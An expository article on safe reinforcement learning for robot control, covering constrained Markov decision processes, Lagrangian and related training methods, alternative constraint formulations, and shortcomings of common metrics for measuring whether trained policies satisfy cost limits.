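# Safe reinforcement learning in high-dimensional tasks: measuring whether constraints are satisfied

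## Background: rewards, costs and the main training methods

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical reward that measures its success. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or danger. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a limit. The usual motivation is the use of machines that act in the physical world. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. While learning, the arm may damage itself or the plant, or injure people working nearby, and a reward for assembled products alone does nothing to prevent this.

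### A robot, its goals and its hazards

In one benchmark task, a small wheeled robot on an open floor must drive into a marked circle, called the goal. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Flat, round danger zones, called hazards, are scattered over the floor. They do not block the robot, so the shortest way to a goal often leads through one. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, introduced this task, and much later work uses it or a close variant.

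The agent is the program that controls the robot. At every time step it receives the state, a list of numbers from the sensors that gives the robot's speed and turning rate and the direction and nearness of goals and hazards. It responds with an action, here two numbers that drive the two wheels. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. An episode is one run of the task, here 1,000 steps, after which the simulator randomly repositions everything. The robot earns a little reward for each movement towards the goal and a larger amount for reaching it. It incurs a cost of 1 at every step it spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise, so the episodic cost is the number of steps spent in hazards.

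In most of the theory, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps ahead counts as about 0.37. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no fixed end, and it makes the agent prefer early rewards to late ones.

The wheeled robot is easy to control. The simple humanoid that Achiam and colleagues trained has a state described by 102 numbers and actions described by 10. High-dimensional tasks like this cannot be solved exactly. Linear programming can find the best policy under a cost limit for a small problem with a finite list of states and known dynamics, but a humanoid agent has to estimate both reward and cost from samples of its own behaviour. Every method described below uses such estimates.

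### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task like the robot's. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. The standard treatment of CMDPs is Eitan Altman's 1999 book.

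Write J(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy π, and C(π) for the expected discounted sum of costs:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

With a cost limit d, the standard problem is then

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the condition is called feasible. The limit is binding if an agent trained only for reward would exceed it. Otherwise, ordinary reinforcement learning solves the problem.

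Two details of this definition affect measurement. The first is that C(π) is an average over episodes, so a robot can satisfy a limit of 25 even if it spends 50 steps in hazards in half of its episodes and none in the rest. Designers can instead constrain the worst episodes, or every step. The second is the discount. Ray and colleagues drop it in their experiments and limit the plain sum of costs over an episode, so readers need to know which sum a limit applies to. A robot that spends one step in forty in a hazard, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, has an undiscounted episodic cost of 25 but, with γ = 0.99, a discounted cost of only about 2.5.

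The standard problem concerns only the final policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) defines a stricter version for cases where training itself can do harm. The final policy should earn as much reward as possible, and every policy during training, including the final one, should keep its cost within the limit d.

### Why designers separate cost from reward

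Instead of setting a constraint, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a hazard, but must then choose the penalty's weight. Ray and colleagues object that there is no known way to work out the right weight for a desired level of safety, at least none that a designer could check before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns to drive through hazards. If it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful, since standing still is the surest way to avoid a penalty.

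Only a narrow range of penalty weights may limit costs while still letting the agent learn to earn reward. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a smaller safe region. The robot earned reward but incurred very high costs with a penalty weight of 1, while a weight of 5 kept costs down but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

The right weight also depends on things unrelated to safety. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best constrained policy unchanged but makes the correct weight ten times as large. A limit such as "at most 25 steps in hazards per episode" keeps its meaning under this change, which seems to be the strongest argument for constraints. People can also state the limit in advance and check afterwards whether it was met. A suitable weight may well exist, but a designer might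 have to train many times to find it.

Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point. Once the system is safe enough, reducing the cost further brings no meaningful benefit, and a limit expresses this where a penalty does not. They also argue that a fixed penalty does not provide for safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. That is true, but they acknowledge that stating the problem as a CMDP does not provide for it either. Any safety during training has to come from the training method.

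Critics of the approach reply that it only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. In the first constrained version of the robot's task, for example, hitting a fragile vase on the floor adds nothing to the cost, so a policy could break the vase in every episode and still satisfy the constraint. Ray and colleagues answer that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They conjecture that such costs would carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, but they offer no experiment to support this. Even if they are right, the critics' basic point still holds, because a measurement of constraint satisfaction is only as good as the cost function it uses.

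### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train an agent under a cost limit keeps the idea of a penalty but lets the algorithm find the weight. The weight is called the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the method works on the expression

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

which the policy should make as large as possible and the multiplier, never negative, as small as possible. The two opposed aims together enforce the limit. If the cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers the expression, without end for as long as the excess lasts. If the cost is below d, the best value for λ is zero and only the reward counts.

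In practice the algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm averages their episodic costs.
2. The algorithm updates the multiplier by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + k(C − d)), where k is a small step size.
3. It adjusts the policy so as to increase J − λC. Stooke and colleagues divide this objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not cause a destabilisingly large change to the network.

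For the third step, most researchers use one of two standard algorithms, both of which keep the new policy close to the old one. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the average divergence between the two policies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) achieves a similar effect with less computation by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. Combined with the Lagrangian method, these algorithms are called TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

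Suppose the limit is 25, the step size k is 0.01 and λ starts at zero. The updates below use invented costs for three batches.

| Batch | Average episodic cost | Excess over limit | New λ | Weight on reward, 1/(1+λ) | Weight on cost, λ/(1+λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | +40 | 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

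The third row shows the method's weakness. The robot is well within its limit, yet the multiplier is higher than it was after the first batch, when the robot was far outside it. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it takes time to fall. Until it does, the robot avoids hazards more than it needs to and loses reward. Once the multiplier has fallen far enough, the cost rises past the limit again before the multiplier can build back up. Stooke and colleagues identify this as the behaviour of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error. As expected with such a controller, the swings in cost and multiplier are a quarter of a cycle out of step.

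Under certain assumptions, Lagrangian methods provably converge to the best feasible policy. But the proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Other training methods

As a remedy, Stooke and colleagues propose PID control, a method also used in thermostats and autopilots. It sets the multiplier to a weighted sum of the present excess (the proportional term), the accumulated excess (the integral term) and the latest rise in cost (the derivative term). If the first two terms each get a weight of 0.01 and the derivative term is off, the same three batches give multipliers of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The multiplier is larger at the start and falls faster once the cost is under the limit. The derivative term acts only when cost is rising, so it can raise the penalty before a violation occurs.

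Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, searches a small trust region around the current policy at each update for the change that most improves reward while keeping the predicted cost within d. It computes new multipliers for each update instead of carrying them over from the last one. Because the prediction is approximate, a line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If no feasible step exists, a recovery step reduces the cost alone.

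CPO comes with a guarantee on every policy during training, which deserves a closer look. It bounds the cost of the next policy by

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the second term is about 1,400 times ε. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted cost of only 100. Unless ε is very small, then, the bound permits more than the worst possible policy could do, and it is better to think of CPO as a method that aims at the limit in each step than as one that certifies it. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) gives two reasons why CPO tends to overshoot in practice: its cost estimates are noisy, and the constraint has no influence on the update until the policy is already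 close to the limit.

First order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS) avoids CPO's computationally intensive second-order calculations. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, first derive the best feasible update for a policy that could take any form, not only one that the network can represent. This update multiplies the old probability of each action by exp((A − νB)/β) and rescales the results. A and B measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average action in that state, ν is a multiplier that rises and falls much as in the Lagrangian method, and β is a fixed constant. Ordinary gradient steps then move the network towards this ideal policy.

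Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O) returns to a fixed penalty but applies it only to predicted cost above the limit d. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) add the term κ · max(0, predicted cost − d) to the PPO objective, which is zero as long as the constraint holds. They prove that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier. However, nobody knows that multiplier in advance, and the worst-case approximation error grows with κ, so users must still choose κ carefully, although this is easier than choosing the weight of an ordinary fixed penalty.

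Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), described in *CRPO* (2020), takes an ordinary step to increase reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it is not. It uses no multiplier. In the example above, CRPO would use the first two updates only to reduce time in hazards and the third only to reach goals.

Sauté, a state-augmenting method from *Saute RL* (2022), changes the task instead of the update. It adds a safety budget to the state, which makes the constraint part of the task's dynamics (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, *CRAX*, 2026). A robot with a budget of 25 that has spent 20 steps in hazards has 5 left, and its policy can respond to that number. Sauté aims to keep almost every episode within the limit, whereas the Lagrangian method controls only the average.

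### What a benchmark supplies

To compare such methods, researchers need common tasks, a cost signal for each task, and an agreed protocol for how long to train, how many times to repeat it, and what to report. A benchmark provides these, usually with implementations of the main algorithms.

Safety Gym (Ray and colleagues, 2019) has three robots of increasing complexity (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") and 18 constrained environments in which the robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds Safety Gym and adds more robots, camera-based tasks, multi-agent tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) offers 11 kinds of robot, 7 tasks and 8 kinds of constraint. All 8 of its algorithms build on TRPO so that differences in results come from the safety component. The CRAX benchmark (Tomilin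 and colleagues, 2026) runs both simulation and training on graphics processors and covers eight families of tasks at three levels of difficulty.

Safety Gym provides the costs but leaves the form of the constraint and the limit to the algorithm and the human designer. Ray and colleagues chose a cost limit of 25 per episode for their own experiments, and this value recurs throughout the literature. Tomilin and colleagues use it for tasks as different as steering a point past hazards and keeping a humanoid below a speed limit.

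## Safety conditions that a constraint can express

A constraint formulation states exactly what must be true of the costs for a policy to count as safe. The standard CMDP uses only one such formulation, a limit on the average cost over episodes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations and points out that researchers have seldom studied how they relate. These relations matter because the same behaviour can satisfy one formulation and badly violate another.

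### Averages, probabilities and worst cases

Write Z for the undiscounted episodic cost, which varies from one episode to the next. The standard expected-cost constraint, here without discounting, limits its average:

E[Z] ≤ d.

A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding d, where p is a tolerance such as 5%:

P(Z > d) ≤ p.

A constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the mean of Z over the worst share α of episodes, for instance the worst tenth:

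CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d, where CVaR_α(Z) = min over b of { b + E[max(0, Z − b)] / α }.

The best value of b in this formula is the cost that separates the worst share from the rest, so the formula adds the average excess of the bad episodes to the point where they begin. Finally, an almost-sure constraint allows no exceptions, or at least none with a probability above zero:

P(Z ≤ d) = 1.

Suppose d is 25 and two policies control the wheeled robot. Policy A spends 20 steps in hazards in every episode. Policy B also averages 20, but it spends none in 90 of every 100 episodes and 200 in each of the other 10.

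| Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 20: passes | 20: passes |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 0%: passes | 10%: fails |
| Mean of the worst tenth at most 25 | 20: passes | 200: fails |
| Every episode at most 25 | passes | fails |
| Zero cost at every step | fails | fails |
| At most 15% of episodes enter a hazard at all | 100%: fails | 10%: passes |

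The last row is a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state at any point in the episode. It favors policy B, whereas the three other rows that distinguish the policies favor policy A, so the formulations don't form a single scale from lax to strict. The right one depends on how the harm occurs. If the hazards are patches of radiation and the robot's electronics tolerate a dose of 25, policy A does no damage and policy B ruins one robot in ten. If a single contact destroys the robot, policy A loses every robot and policy B still loses one in ten. If each step in a hazard causes the same small amount of wear, the two policies do equal harm, and the average is the right quantity to limit.

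A chance constraint also doesn't measure how far the failed episodes exceed the cost limit. Policy B's failure rate would still be 10% if those episodes each had a cost of 30 or 1,000 instead of 200, but its CVaR would change.

### Which conditions imply which

The almost-sure limit is the strictest of the conditions on Z. If no episode has a cost above 25, then neither the average cost nor the mean cost of any worst share of episodes can exceed 25. A CVaR limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes is weaker, but it still implies the average limit, because the mean cost of the worst tenth is at least as high as the mean cost of all episodes. It also keeps fewer than a tenth of episodes above 25, because if a full tenth exceeded 25, their mean would too.

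The average limit and the chance constraint do not imply each other. A policy with a cost of zero in 96% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest satisfies a 5% chance constraint, yet its average cost is 40. An average limit does give a weak guarantee on the share of high-cost episodes through Markov's inequality. Because cost is never negative, the share of episodes with a cost of at least a is at most E[Z]/a. With an average of 25, at most 5% of episodes can therefore have a cost of 500 or more. To guarantee through this inequality alone that at most 5% of episodes reach 25, the designer would have to lower the average limit to 1.25. The bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because Policy B, with an average of 20, reaches 200 in 10% of episodes, which is the most the inequality allows.

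Wachi and colleagues prove a similar result for the joint chance constraint. The probability that the robot is in a hazard at some step is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps:

P(some state is unsafe) ≤ Σ P(state at step t is unsafe) = E[number of unsafe steps].

A limit of 0.05 on the expected number of unsafe steps thus guarantees that at most 5% of episodes enter a hazard. The survey calls this a conservative approximation because every policy that meets the substitute condition also meets the original one, but the substitute may rule out acceptable policies, possibly a great many. For example, Policy B enters a hazard in 10% of its episodes, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 20, which is 200 times that probability. The customary limit of 25 on the expected number gives no information about the probability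 of entering a hazard, because a probability can never exceed 1.

If the environment assigns a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step of an episode and 0 to every other step, the expected cost exactly equals the probability of entering a hazard. The state then needs one extra bit to record whether the robot has already been in a hazard, because the cost of a position depends on it.

### Limits on single steps

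A limit "at every step" is ambiguous. The weaker version, E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t for every t, requires the average cost at each step to stay within a threshold ξ_t. The strict version, P(c_t ≤ ξ_t) = 1 for every t, requires the cost to stay within the threshold at every step of every episode. Policy B can satisfy the weaker version. If its 200 unsafe steps are equally likely to fall anywhere in a 1,000-step episode, the expected cost at each step is 0.02, which is below the 0.025 per step that a limit of 25 per episode allows.

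*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) uses the strict version, which applies the constraint at every step. Each state has a cost between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if its cost is above a threshold τ. The total violation is the sum of max(0, cost − τ) over all steps, so it counts only the excess above τ. An ordinary limit on the summed cost lets low-cost steps offset high-cost ones. For example, with τ = 0.5, steps with costs of 0.9 and 0.1 deviate from the threshold by +0.4 and −0.4. These deviations cancel in an ordinary sum, but the step-wise violation is 0.4.

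Xiong and colleagues call a policy feasible only if it has zero probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Some states allow no such policy. A robot heading for a hazard too fast to brake is not yet in an unsafe state, but nothing it does can reliably keep it out of one. To find these potentially unsafe states, Xiong and colleagues start with a list of the unsafe states and work backwards from the end of the episode. At each step they add every state in which all the available actions might lead to a state already on the list. A feasible policy exists exactly when the starting state is not on the final list.

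This calculation needs a finite set of states and knowledge of which transitions are possible, and neither is available for a robot with continuous sensor readings. Current neural-network policies also typically assign some probability to every action, including the one that steers into the hazard, so close to a hazard they can hardly meet a zero-probability condition unless something else filters their actions.

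Limits on sums and limits on steps are nevertheless closely connected. Wachi and colleagues use a remaining budget η, which starts at d and changes after every step by the rule

η ← (η − c)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for costs. The discounted sum of costs stays within d exactly when the cost of each step is no larger than the budget remaining at that step. Sauté's safety budget works in the same way. With the budget as a moving threshold, the strict per-step formulation covers both the almost-sure limit on a sum and the fixed limit on every step.

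The survey also derives the ordinary average limit as a special case of the weaker per-step version. This result seems less useful in practice than it first appears, because the thresholds in the proof are the expected remaining budgets. These depend on how much the policy has already used, so a designer cannot write them down in advance. Fixed thresholds cannot replace them. In a two-step episode with a limit of 1 on the expected total, a policy may use the whole 1 on either step, so both thresholds must be at least 1. But those thresholds also allow a policy that uses 1 on each step, for a total of 2.

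Wachi and colleagues say the choice depends on the application and note that almost-sure conditions usually give more safety and less reward. Convenience probably also influences the choice, because the algorithms in popular software libraries mostly solve either the average or the almost-sure version of the limit on a sum.

### What discounting does

The survey's definitions allow costs to have their own discount factor, but benchmarks such as GUARD and CRAX use the same factor for rewards and costs. This is practical because reward minus λ times cost is then an ordinary discounted reward, which any standard algorithm can maximise.

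The discounted sum is an odd measure of safety because it counts late unsafe steps far less than early ones. With γ = 0.99, 25 unsafe steps count as about 22.2 at the start of a 1,000-step episode but only about 0.001 at the end. Each step without cost also increases the remaining budget by about 1%, so a budget of 25 grows to 100 after 138 such steps, which is enough to allow a cost of 1 at every later step for ever. A robot could therefore avoid hazards for 138 steps, spend the other 862 inside one, and still satisfy a discounted limit of 25.

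Discounting costs makes sense if the task has a 1% chance of ending at each step, because the discounted sum is then the expected total cost before the task ends. But most benchmark episodes run for a fixed number of steps unless the robot falls over, and a hazard is just as dangerous late in an episode as it is early on.

The CRAX benchmark uses both discounted and undiscounted sums of cost. Tomilin and colleagues state the constraint as a limit on expected discounted cost that must hold from every starting state, with d = 25 and γ = 0.99. In their results, they report the final policy's undiscounted cost averaged over 128 evaluation episodes and call the policy safe if this average is below 25.

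Leaving out discounting makes their test stricter than the stated constraint, since the plain sum of non-negative costs is never smaller than the discounted sum. The difference can be large. On the easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal task, PPO trained for reward alone ends with an average cost of 100.4, four times the limit. If that cost falls evenly over the 1,000 steps, its discounted value is only about 10, so the unconstrained agent satisfies the stated constraint on average. The undiscounted figure is surely more useful to publish, but it measures a different quantity from the one in the formula.

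The test is more lenient than the formula about starting states. Suppose that the robot begins 10 of the 128 episodes surrounded by hazards and spends the first 200 steps of each in them, while each of the other 118 episodes has a cost of 10. The average cost is 24.8, so the policy counts as safe. Yet 200 unsafe steps at the start have a discounted cost of about 87, more than three times what the constraint permits from any starting state. To test the constraint as stated, an evaluator would have to choose many starting states, including difficult ones, and run repeated episodes from each. The average also leaves the tail of the cost distribution untested, and Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate only expected-cost limits.

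The discount can also decide whether a method has any effect. Tomilin and colleagues varied the factor that PPOSauté, their PPO version of Sauté, applies to its budget, with three training runs per setting. These are the results on the easiest Point Goal level:

| Budget discount | Reward | Episodic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36.9 | 99.8 |
| 0.99 | 34.6 | 93.6 |
| 0.999 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to a discounted total of 20. A budget that starts at 25 can therefore never run out if no step costs more than 1, which would explain why the agent ignored the hazards. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent stayed out of the hazards but learned nothing useful.

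*OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, avoids the mismatch by discounting only the reward. It leaves the cost undiscounted both in the constraint and in the test of whether a policy meets it.

### Several limits at once

A robot usually has more than one thing to avoid. With m costs in a CMDP, a policy is feasible only if

C_i(π) ≤ d_i for every i from 1 to m.

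The Lagrangian method can handle several limits by using one multiplier for each. Safety Gym supports this by giving a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object at every step. In their own experiments, though, Ray and colleagues combine these into one cost, which is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise.

Merging costs can hide a violation of one of the limits. Suppose a designer will tolerate 20 steps per episode in hazards but only 5 touching vases, and merges the two into a limit of 25. A policy that spends 4 steps in hazards and 19 touching vases has a merged cost of at most 23, so it passes despite exceeding the vase limit almost fourfold. The all-or-nothing cost can hide even more, because touching a vase while standing in a hazard adds nothing to it, so a robot that spends 20 steps doing both at once has a merged cost of only 20.

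Ray and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms by a common standard. A single number is a reasonable simplification for that purpose, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a robot meets its safety requirements.

*OmniPiano* combines its enabled costs in a weighted sum. The available costs cover excessive control or joint motion, contact between the hands, actuator power and risks to particular joints. The weights partly reintroduce a problem that constraints were meant to remove, because they set how much of one kind of harm offsets another. A policy can therefore compensate for more collisions between the hands by using less power.

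The designer can choose weights that keep every cost within its limit by dividing each average cost by its own limit and requiring the total to be at most 1. No single cost can then exceed its limit, because the others are never negative. But this condition is stricter than the separate limits. In the example above, a robot with 12 steps in hazards and 3 in contact with vases meets both limits but fails this condition, because its total is 12/20 + 3/5 = 1.2.

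The alternative is to keep the costs separate. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which concerns learning from recorded data, describes an agent with a separate budget for each cost, such as one for collisions and one for battery use. The agent learns a separate estimate of each future cost and may choose only actions that are safe under all the estimates. However, an action can be safe under each estimate even when no single continuation stays within every budget. For example, the agent may have a short route home that saves battery and a clear route that avoids collisions, but no route that does both.

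*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests three limits together in a drone experiment. A simulated four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) tries to follow a vertical loop while staying below a ceiling at 3 metres and between two walls, each 1 metre from the centre line. Following the loop exactly would break these limits. The experiment measures constraint satisfaction by the share of sampled episodes without a violation and by the largest violation across all three limits. Every training run had 100% safe episodes and a largest violation of zero.

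Both scores are demanding, because a good result on one limit cannot offset a bad result on another. They also suit this problem unusually well, because all three limits concern position, so the violations are all in metres and the largest has a clear meaning. For a robot with limits on collisions, temperature and battery charge, an evaluator would have to put the violations on a common scale first or report them separately.

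### Rules about order and timing

Some requirements concern the order of events, such as "switch off the saw before opening the guard", or their timing, such as "return to the charger within five minutes". Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its main operators are G ("always") and F ("at some time"). Signal temporal logic applies these operators to measurements over time intervals. *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) defines G[a,b] as "at all times from a to b" and F[a,b] as "at some time from a to b", and applies each to a statement that some function of the measurements is at least zero.

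A rule for the wheeled robot, with distances in metres and time in steps, might be

F[0,300](0.5 − distance to charger ≥ 0) and G[0,1000](distance to nearest hazard − 0.2 ≥ 0).

In words, the robot must come within half a metre of the charger during the first 300 steps and must always stay at least 0.2 metres from every hazard.

A rule like this is either true or false of an episode, but signal temporal logic also provides a graded score, called robustness. A positive score means that the rule holds with a margin, and a negative score means a violation. The score for F is the largest value in the interval, the score for G is the smallest, and the score for "and" is the smaller of the two results. If the robot gets as close as 0.1 metres to the charger in time and never gets closer than 0.35 metres to a hazard, the two parts score 0.4 and 0.15, so the episode scores 0.15. If it once comes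 as close as 0.15 metres to a hazard, the episode scores −0.05. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses this score in a monitor that checks a controller while it is running.

Robustness measures how badly the robot broke the rule at the worst moment, whereas episodic cost in Safety Gym measures how long the robot was unsafe. An episode with one unsafe step at 0.15 metres has the same robustness as an episode with 200 such steps, but a much lower cost. Reporting both would be sensible.

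Training under such rules is harder than training under an ordinary cost limit. *ILCL* (2025), which infers temporal rules from demonstrations and then trains a policy to obey them, explains that whether a rule holds depends on the whole sequence of states, and the agent gets this signal only when the episode ends. For example, a single state in which the guard is open does not show whether the saw was switched off first. *ILCL* adapts the Lagrangian method to this late and infrequent signal. For simple rules about order, the designer can instead add a memory bit to the state that records whether the saw is off, and assign a cost of 1 the first time the guard opens before the saw is off. The rule then becomes an ordinary cost whose expected value is the probability of breaking the rule.

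*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) compares five methods on linear temporal logic, an older form without measurements or time intervals. The agents have to follow rules that they did not practise in training. The comparison gives a success rate, a violation rate and the number of steps taken. These are the rates for one of the rules, with the remainder calculated from them:

| Method | Success rate | Violation rate | Neither |
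|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepLTL | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GenZ-LTL (the paper's own method) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The last column presumably covers episodes that ended with the task unfinished and no prohibition broken. For safety, these failures are very different from violations. RAD-embeddings succeeded slightly more often than DeepLTL, so a single "satisfaction rate" would have ranked it higher, even though it broke the rule about eight times as often. On another rule, LTL2Action had no violations but succeeded in only 51% of episodes.

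*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a single score, the probability of satisfying the whole rule, and reports that its planning method scores well on both finite-horizon rules and rules that run forever. Unlike a cost limit on a fixed episode, a rule that runs forever cannot always be settled by a finite test. Such a test can show that a robot broke the rule "never enter a hazard", but not that the robot will always keep it. For the rule "keep returning to the charger forever", a finite test cannot show either that the robot broke the rule or that it will keep it. Any satisfaction probability for these rules therefore has to rest partly on a model of how the robot and its surroundings will behave after the test ends.

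## Measuring the violations of a trained policy

After training, an evaluator can freeze the policy, run it for a number of episodes and record each episodic cost. Most published figures on the safety of a trained policy summarize these costs. A policy may look safe because the summary leaves out its failures, or because none happened during the test.

### What the common measures leave out

The simplest measure is the mean episodic cost, J_c, which is the average undiscounted cost of the test episodes. It does not measure how unevenly the costs are distributed, as policies A and B showed in the last section.

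A robot can also get a low mean cost by failing early. Many tasks with legged robots end the episode when the robot falls, so it incurs no further cost. For example, if a task lasts up to 2,000 steps and each step above a speed limit has a cost of 1, a humanoid that falls after 100 steps, 20 of them too fast, has an episodic cost of 20 and stays within a cost limit of 25. A humanoid that walks to the end and is too fast for 50 steps exceeds the cost limit, although it broke the speed limit in 2.5% of its steps, compared with 20% for the one that fell. In the results of Tomilin and colleagues, FOCOPS has a mean cost of only 3.1 on the easiest level of the humanoid speed-limit task, but its reward is 228, against 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. The cost alone doesn't show whether the humanoid walked slowly, stood still or fell. Reporting the average episode length next to the mean cost would help.

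Tasks differ in how much cost a careless robot incurs, so a mean over several tasks is hard to read. Ray and colleagues therefore use a normalised violation for the Safety Gym benchmark:

M = max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c of unconstrained PPO − d), with ε = 10⁻⁶.

The numerator is the excess over the limit. The denominator is the excess of an agent that PPO trained for reward alone. If that agent ends with a mean cost of 65 and the limit is 25, a policy with a mean cost of 35 scores 10/40 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that the policy met the limit on average, and a score of 1 means that it was as unsafe as an agent that ignored costs. These are the scores at the end of training, averaged over the tasks for each robot:

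| Method | Point | Car | Doggo (four legs) | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.065 | 0.593 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 0.975 | 0.909 | 1.513 | 1.132 |

The score treats all policies below the limit alike, whether their cost is 0 or 24.9. Above the limit, it depends on PPO's cost on the same task. An excess of 10 scores 0.25 in the example above, but only 0.05 on a task where PPO's final cost is 225, although the robot spends the same extra time in hazards. Using PPO as the baseline also disadvantages methods that build on other algorithms. CPO is a constrained form of TRPO, which scores 1.513 on the Doggo tasks. CPO scores 1.065 there, so it removed about 30% of TRPO's excess, even though a score above 1 suggests that it did worse than ignoring the cost.

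The small constant ε only prevents division by zero, so when PPO already meets the limit, even a slight violation by another policy gets a huge score. On two of CRAX's easiest tasks, PPO ends with mean costs of 15.0 and 20.2, both under the limit of 25. The denominator on these tasks would be one millionth, and a policy with a mean cost of 25.1 would score 100,000. Anyone who applies the formula to a new benchmark should first remove the tasks on which PPO already meets the limit.

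Averaging the score hides much more, because it doesn't show how violations are spread across runs. PPO-Lagrangian's 0.026 is an average over 18 tasks with three training runs each. The table would show the same value if all 54 runs had exceeded the limit slightly, or if 53 had met it exactly and one had exceeded it by 1.4 times as much as PPO did.

### Violation rates and reward before a violation

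A violation rate is the share of episodes that break a stated condition, such as "no contact with a hazard" or "at most 25 steps in hazards". *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses it for agents that must infer an unstated constraint from expert demonstrations. The experimenters build the true constraint into the simulation, withhold it from the agent, and count the episodes that break it, whatever constraint the agent has inferred. Checking against the inferred constraint could miss violations, since an agent that inferred too lax a constraint could obey it in every episode and still break the true one.

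Like a chance constraint, the rate does not account for how serious each violation is. It also depends on the length of the episode, so comparisons between tasks can be misleading. If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering a hazard at each step, its violation rate is 2% in episodes of 200 steps, 9.5% in episodes of 1,000 and 18% in episodes of 2,000. CRAX has tasks of all three lengths.

Liu and colleagues pair the violation rate with feasible cumulative rewards, the reward that the agent collects before it first breaks the constraint. This prevents an agent from raising its score by violating the constraint. For example, a robot that cuts through a hazard on the way to its first goal gets no credit for that goal. But the measure ignores everything after the first violation, so a robot that touches a hazard once at step 50 and then drives carefully scores the same as one that stays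 in the hazard from step 50 until the end.

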